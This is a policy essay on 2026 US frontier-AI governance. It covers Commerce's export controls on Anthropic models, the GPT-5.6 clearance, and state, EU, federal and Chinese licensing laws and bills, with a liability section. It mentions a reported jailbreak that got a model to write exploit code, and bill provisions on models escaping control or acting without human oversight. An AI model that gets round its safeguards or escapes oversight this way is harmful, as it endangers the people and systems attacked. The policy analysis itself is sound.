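Section 3(c), which became the best-known part of the order, provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those laws ten days later.

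### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access, or face criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

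Lutnick gave no reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported the problem. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

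David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The letter supports Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was, but not on whether the company refused to act.

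On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for current and future models. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government access to future frontier models before release. Commerce could reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that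 some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### Clearing GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

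The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that it would start with 20 partners, and that Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported a milder description from OpenAI, which said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. None of the licensing proposals described earlier would have officials vet a model's customers individually at launch.

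OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the model's strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself. This result placed the model below the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI agreed to the preview as the fastest route to a wide release, but objected to making such reviews permanent, partly because they keep the best tools from people defending computer systems.

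The administration cleared the model for general release on 7 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI launched it two days later. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### The August framework and the audit deadline

A White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Companies reviewed the finished framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished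 on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, since they cannot be recalled once released. The exclusion makes sense only if open models are too far behind to matter, or if the administration mainly wants to give defenders early access to the strongest systems.

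In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate White House accord on AI. Its four commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

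These pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the published commitments makes a release depend on the auditors' findings. The government's testers may also have become less independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were informally reporting to a White House office.

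### Is using a model abroad an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, uses such letters to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. For this letter, Commerce relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

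The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires before identifying such a technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do. That may be true of these letters in general, but it does not settle whether the Act required more for an emerging technology.

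The second provision, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a licence when an export risks helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported attack capabilities give this concern some factual basis. But Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which the firm calls unprecedented. The rule is a weak justification for restrictions that also apply to people in countries such as Canada.

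The hardest question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's computers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and the industry relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

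To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release unless it reveals the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

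Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that an answer containing attack code might itself be controlled technology. On that theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. The letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

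The government's position is strongest on model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model itself. But a control limited to weights would have affected foreign staff at Anthropic and almost none of its customers.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company, used Fable 5 in products that draft and manage legal cases. TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* reports that Legion employs developers in Canada and lost access when Anthropic complied with the letter. On 23 June, Legion sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud. It also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has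 exempted from a separate law on emergency economic powers. This last argument matters less because Commerce did not rely on that law.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The government can argue that the case is moot because the order no longer exists. Courts make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily and could easily start again. Lutnick's written warning that Commerce might reimpose the licence helps Legion invoke that exception, though a judge could still find the prospect too speculative. Until a court rules, Commerce can threaten another company with the same letter, and that company will not know whether the letter is lawful.

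### Whether it amounts to licensing

Measured against the definition of a licence, the government's actions in 2026 differ a great deal.

| Measure | Could the company lawfully go ahead without permission? | Main pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable controls, June | Not with any foreign user | Criminal and civil penalties |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June–July | Yes | A White House request, two weeks after the Anthropic letter |
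| Voluntary framework, August | Yes | The possibility of export controls |
| Audit pledges, December | Yes | A public promise |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy organisation, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together create a licensing regime, although no single step does. It points out that the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the June actions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by size, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

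The administration says that participation is voluntary and that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific danger. Kessler told the House committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos, not because they had decided to regulate more heavily. OpenAI also called its participation voluntary.

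Kessler weakened this account at the same hearing. S&P Global reported that, when asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that bypassed Trump's order, and that the industry now knew this. A developer that hears this from the head of the export-control agency has good reason to ask the government before releasing a model.

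The Mythos and Fable controls were therefore a real licence, though they applied to only two models for 18 days. The GPT-5.6 clearance was not a licence, because OpenAI could lawfully have launched even if officials had never replied, at the risk of receiving a letter like Anthropic's that evening. Officials had something closer to a power to block, on an uncertain legal basis, and companies seek approval first to avoid its use. The Center for American Progress goes somewhat too far when it treats this as settled control over the whole industry, since its evidence of actual restrictions comes from two companies in a single month.

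### Fast, secret and hard to appeal

The informal system was much faster than ordinary rulemaking, whose steps can take 360 days. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, a year-long procedure would have been too slow. The delays it caused were also short. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days.

But the government had already had a chance to look for problems. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its launch, and that Commerce acted within a day of a corporate complaint. Commerce could have given Anthropic a short deadline to show that other models produced the same results. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic later tested GPT-5.5 and one of its own less capable models and confirmed that both did.

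Some of the secrecy is defensible. Detailed cyber tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact pass mark could train its model to stay just under it. Neither reason justifies hiding how the government picks trusted partners. According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry does not know which models are covered. A small developer that was not at the August meeting might not learn that its model is covered until the product is nearly finished. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

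Anthropic has some grounds to suspect unequal treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. His department was already fighting Anthropic in court after labelling it a supply-chain risk, and courts have disagreed about that dispute. In the August ruling that found unlawful retaliation, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In September a divided appeals court ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding the company's models on security grounds, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Neither ruling concerned the export controls. The restrictions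 on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although they negotiated with OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic 90 minutes when its model was already out.

Published criteria would have made it easier to tell caution from hostility, and an appeal would have given Anthropic somewhere to make its case. The June order creates no right that a developer can enforce in court. In his final letter, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the licence and did not promise notice or a hearing first. Customers such as Legion had no part in the negotiations.

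Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Several bills now in Congress would write such approval into law. Officials could still act almost as fast under a statute that let them stop a release immediately for a few days, provided they then gave the developer their reasons and defended the order before a judge.

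## Disclosure, power to block, permission: the laws and bills compared

Only two of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would clearly make a company wait for permission. Most of the others would let companies release models without permission but allow officials to stop dangerous ones. The frontier safety laws that American states have already passed require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but let them decide whether to release a model.

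### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model by the time of its release and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

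New York's RAISE Act, as amended, applies from January 2027 and follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

None of these laws requires a licence. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its report and release the model on the same day, before any official has read the report. The state can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company writes the framework and can make it easy to meet. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

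Disclosure still has some value because it turns a company's promises into duties that a state can enforce. Many advocates want much more. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

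The Act does not make a provider wait for approval before release. But it goes beyond disclosure, because the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a power to block, but officials would mostly use it after release, when it is too late to recall published weights.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, having led work on it with the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

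- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
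- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years. It must hire an independent verifier that holds a federal licence.

The registration rule resembles a licence in that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for ignoring the rule is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company of this size could easily afford.

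The bill requires verifiers, but not developers, to get a licence. An applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough. Once hired, a verifier reports on the developer at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has seven more to say whether that response is adequate. A bad report does not stop a release. If the verifier thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

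The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is an unusual standard for a safety inspection. A very profitable or medically useful model could pass with greater risks than a mediocre one. That may be sensible public policy, but a safety tester's training would be little help in estimating the benefits.

Verification would also start slowly. Officials have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one that can take on a client. If officials take the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessments are at least 18 months away.

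### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders has no such delay. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

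This definition excludes the customer who uses a chemistry study aid to poison one stranger. It also excludes mass manipulation of opinion, which avoids the worst First Amendment problems. The harm threshold is high, but the word "imminent" adds less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a Secretary could argue that any model that carries such a chance today poses an imminent risk. A court might require something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

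The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days. If the company requests a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The penalty for violations is up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

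This is a much fairer procedure than Anthropic got in June. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. But the Secretary, or someone the Secretary picks, presides over the hearing, and no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the company challenges the law itself as unconstitutional. An order as short as the 18-day controls on Fable 5 could therefore end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

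The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have stopped Lutnick from using an export-control letter for that purpose, but it might not have stopped the letter he sent, which gave no reasons. An official could avoid the procedure by citing a smaller danger or a different one, such as help to a foreign military.

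The bill has two further gaps. First, the Commerce Department may raise the compute and spending thresholds but may not lower them, so even an emergency order could not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however dangerous it was. Second, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the blocked model's answers, but a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model.

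Trahan released a revised version in December, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block, and still has no binding federal safety standards.

### Weaker and unfinished powers to block

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make blocking harder, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, which is strange because preventing that harm is the only reason to bring the case.

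The draft covers disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use almost the same figures, but the draft differs from them in who must act and what must be proved. The draft's evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects such auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

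Requiring Commerce to win in court first protects the developer from a mistaken order. After June, Anthropic had good reason to fear an arbitrary order, and a judge is a better check on that than the official who issued it. But the draft doesn't allow even a short emergency stop, so the public stays exposed until Commerce wins.

A Senate draft was less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for developers and a government power to block certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge blocks in federal court. The main negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. By October a deal looked distant, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*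 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

A separate House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

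### Review before release: the Romney bill and the SAFE AI Act

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that came close to licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Anyone who wanted to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would first have had to run a test designed by the office and send in the results. The test would in effect have measured uplift, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

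The office could then start a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and prohibit the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. It had to explain any refusal, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison.

Even so, the bill created a power to block rather than a licence. It made it unlawful to release a model that the office had prohibited, but it did not require officials to start a review or developers to wait for the outcome. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation, and a rule barring release during a review would have brought the scheme much closer to permission.

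Another drafting problem was that a model counted as covered only if it was "accessible to users in the United States", but the test had to come before release. Read literally, the definition would exclude many of the unreleased models that the office was supposed to check, though a court would probably try to avoid that result.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is stronger. Hashim and colleagues say it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

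The draft's sponsors describe its power to stop models as narrow. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. Both accounts describe a draft that combines binding standards with a power to block. A developer whose model has passed its tests and meets the standards does not also need an official's approval. In practice, though, if only government evaluators can perform a compulsory test and they are too busy to start, the developer would have to wait just as it would for a licence.

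One provision could restrict developers more than an ordinary licence would. It would let Commerce's AI centre require companies to maintain human oversight and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the timetable the draft's biggest weakness because most measures would not apply for 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once.

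### Bills that require permission

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because an advanced model would need approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the regime, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The developer would have to satisfy an outside body that its model was acceptable before selling it, and a shortage of verifiers would delay every release.

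The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would control an earlier step. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. They would have to give the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten.

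Like any licence to train, the permit could require security before there is a model to steal, but officials would have to rely on forecasts. The department would also define "advanced" AI itself and could change the definition as technology improved. This would avoid the problem of outdated compute thresholds, but it would give one official great power over an industry, backed by criminal penalties.

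### China's approval of public services

China has gone furthest in requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works as a licence, because a company submits its assessment, the internet regulator tests the service, and the company waits for clearance before opening it to the public.

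The rules do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do little about theft or dangerous use inside a laboratory. Much of the testing is political. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". The Chinese system shows that a government can review chatbots before launch without stopping the industry from growing. It also shows how easily officials can use that review to control what chatbots say, and an American court would almost certainly strike down such controls.

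### The same five questions for each

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Step it controls | Who tests | Who must prove the case | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (RAISE and SB 315 are similar) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on large companies | None; it requires disclosure | Developer | State, if it sues | Release goes ahead |
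| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Sale in the EU, mostly after release | Developer; the Commission may also test | Commission, to restrict a model | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | Development, internal use and release | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead |
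| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Mainly release | Self-certified evaluators | Commerce, in court | Release goes ahead |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Release | Undecided | Undecided | Release goes ahead |
| Romney bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Release | Developer, using the government's test | Review office | Release goes ahead after testing and notice |
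| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Internal use and release | Government evaluators | Developer on standards; Commerce to block | Release goes ahead if the model has passed its tests |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Release | Independent verifiers | Developer | Release stays unlawful |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Companies working on "advanced" AI | Training and development | New department | Developer | Work stays unlawful |
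| China's Interim Measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Public launch | Developer, then regulator | Developer | Launch waits |

The last column separates the licences from the rest, but the rest differ greatly in strength. A Secretary who can suspend a model in an afternoon has far more control than a state attorney general who can sue over a missing report, though in both cases the release proceeds if the government does nothing.

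### One model under three bills

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over three years it has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. It plans to release the model on 1 March. That morning, its outside verifier finds a jailbreak that makes the model attack hospital networks, and concludes that an attack could kill more than 50 people.

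Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company could still release the model that day. The verifier would have until 4 March to alert the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 5 March without warning, the company would have to comply on the order's timetable. It could request a hearing until 15 March, and the Secretary would have to decide by 14 April. The provisional order would expire on 19 April at the latest. A final order issued that day could keep the model offline until 18 July. The company could ask a judge to review the evidence only once a final order was in place.

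Under Anthropic's draft, the company could also release on 1 March. Commerce would have to prepare its own case and take it to court, because the verifier's conclusion would carry no special weight. The public could keep using the model unless a judge blocked it. Commerce would argue mainly from the harm to hospitals, but the judge would also have to consider the harm to the company and its customers.

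Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model on 1 March without prior approval. If its application was still pending when the verifier found the problem, the company would have to repair the model before anyone outside could use it. If approval had come in February, the company would already have a licence despite the problem, and the government would also need a power to block the release. Hashim and colleagues say the Act includes one.

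If the verifier is wrong, and the attack is no worse than what other public models can already do, as Anthropic said about the jailbreak in June, the FRONTIER Act could keep a harmless model offline for weeks before a judge saw the case. The MONITOR Act could delay it for as long as the review took. Anthropic's draft would probably cause no interruption. Which bill looks best therefore depends on how often verifiers raise false alarms, and nobody has the records to estimate that.

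The bills are easier to compare for an open-weight release, because an emergency order on 5 March and a later court victory would both come too late. Of these three bills, only the MONITOR Act would require officials to decide before publication.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can override state law on a subject, which is called preemption. President Trump has pushed for a single national policy, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept passing AI laws. The federal bills of 2026 changed direction on preemption within six months.

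In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to their category of large developers.

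The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still apply their general laws, regulate deployers and protect children, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

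The second area includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state licensing law would probably fall under that clause. The July bill would therefore have stopped states from requiring permission, and it would not have created a federal requirement.

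Anthropic's October draft went further and, according to Hashim, would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The company's head of federal affairs later said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim and colleagues report that by December none of the three main bills (the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE) would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

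A single national rule makes most sense for licensing. If several states required approval, a developer might have to satisfy the strictest of them or withdraw from a large market, and each state would need experts in testing models, who are scarce. Separate state disclosure rules cause much less trouble, because a company can send nearly the same report to three states. The argument for preempting SB 53 is therefore weak unless Congress replaces it with something at least as strong. The July FRONTIER Act partly met that condition. It would have added licensed verifiers and emergency orders, and required developers to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. But it would also have prevented states from responding if those measures proved inadequate.

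None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form soon. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. Democrats then won control of Congress and take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A licensing bill would also need either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

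## The legal grounds on which a developer could be liable

Even without new legislation from Congress, people in the United States who are harmed by an AI model can sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets injured people claim damages. However, it is difficult to win against a company that trained the model but did not put it to the harmful use.

A claim against a developer could rest on negligence, on product liability, on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, or on vicarious liability, which would treat the model somewhat like an employee. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Yale Journal on Regulation) argues that courts should build mainly on negligence, the only one of these that clearly applies to AI developers today. Most earlier scholars preferred the other grounds. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey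 2026) proposes different rules for different uses of AI and different kinds of harm.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a company trains a model and a software firm builds it into a security product. A criminal buys the product and uses it to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. To win a negligence claim against the company that trained the model, the patient's family has to prove four things:

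- duty: the developer owed people like the patient reasonable care;
- breach: it failed to take that care;
- causation: the failure led to the death, and the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible;
- damage: the patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The other grounds mostly change the second item. In a product liability claim, the family would have to prove a defect in the model, and under strict liability it would not have to prove fault. Either way, it would still have to prove causation and damage.

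Damage is easy to prove when someone has died. It is harder when a criminal has only stolen money, because negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. A voter whom a chatbot has persuaded to change their mind would probably have no claim. The usual rule on duty is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, but judges can make exceptions on policy grounds. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. A developer would like a similar exception for the misuse of general-purpose models, but Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible.

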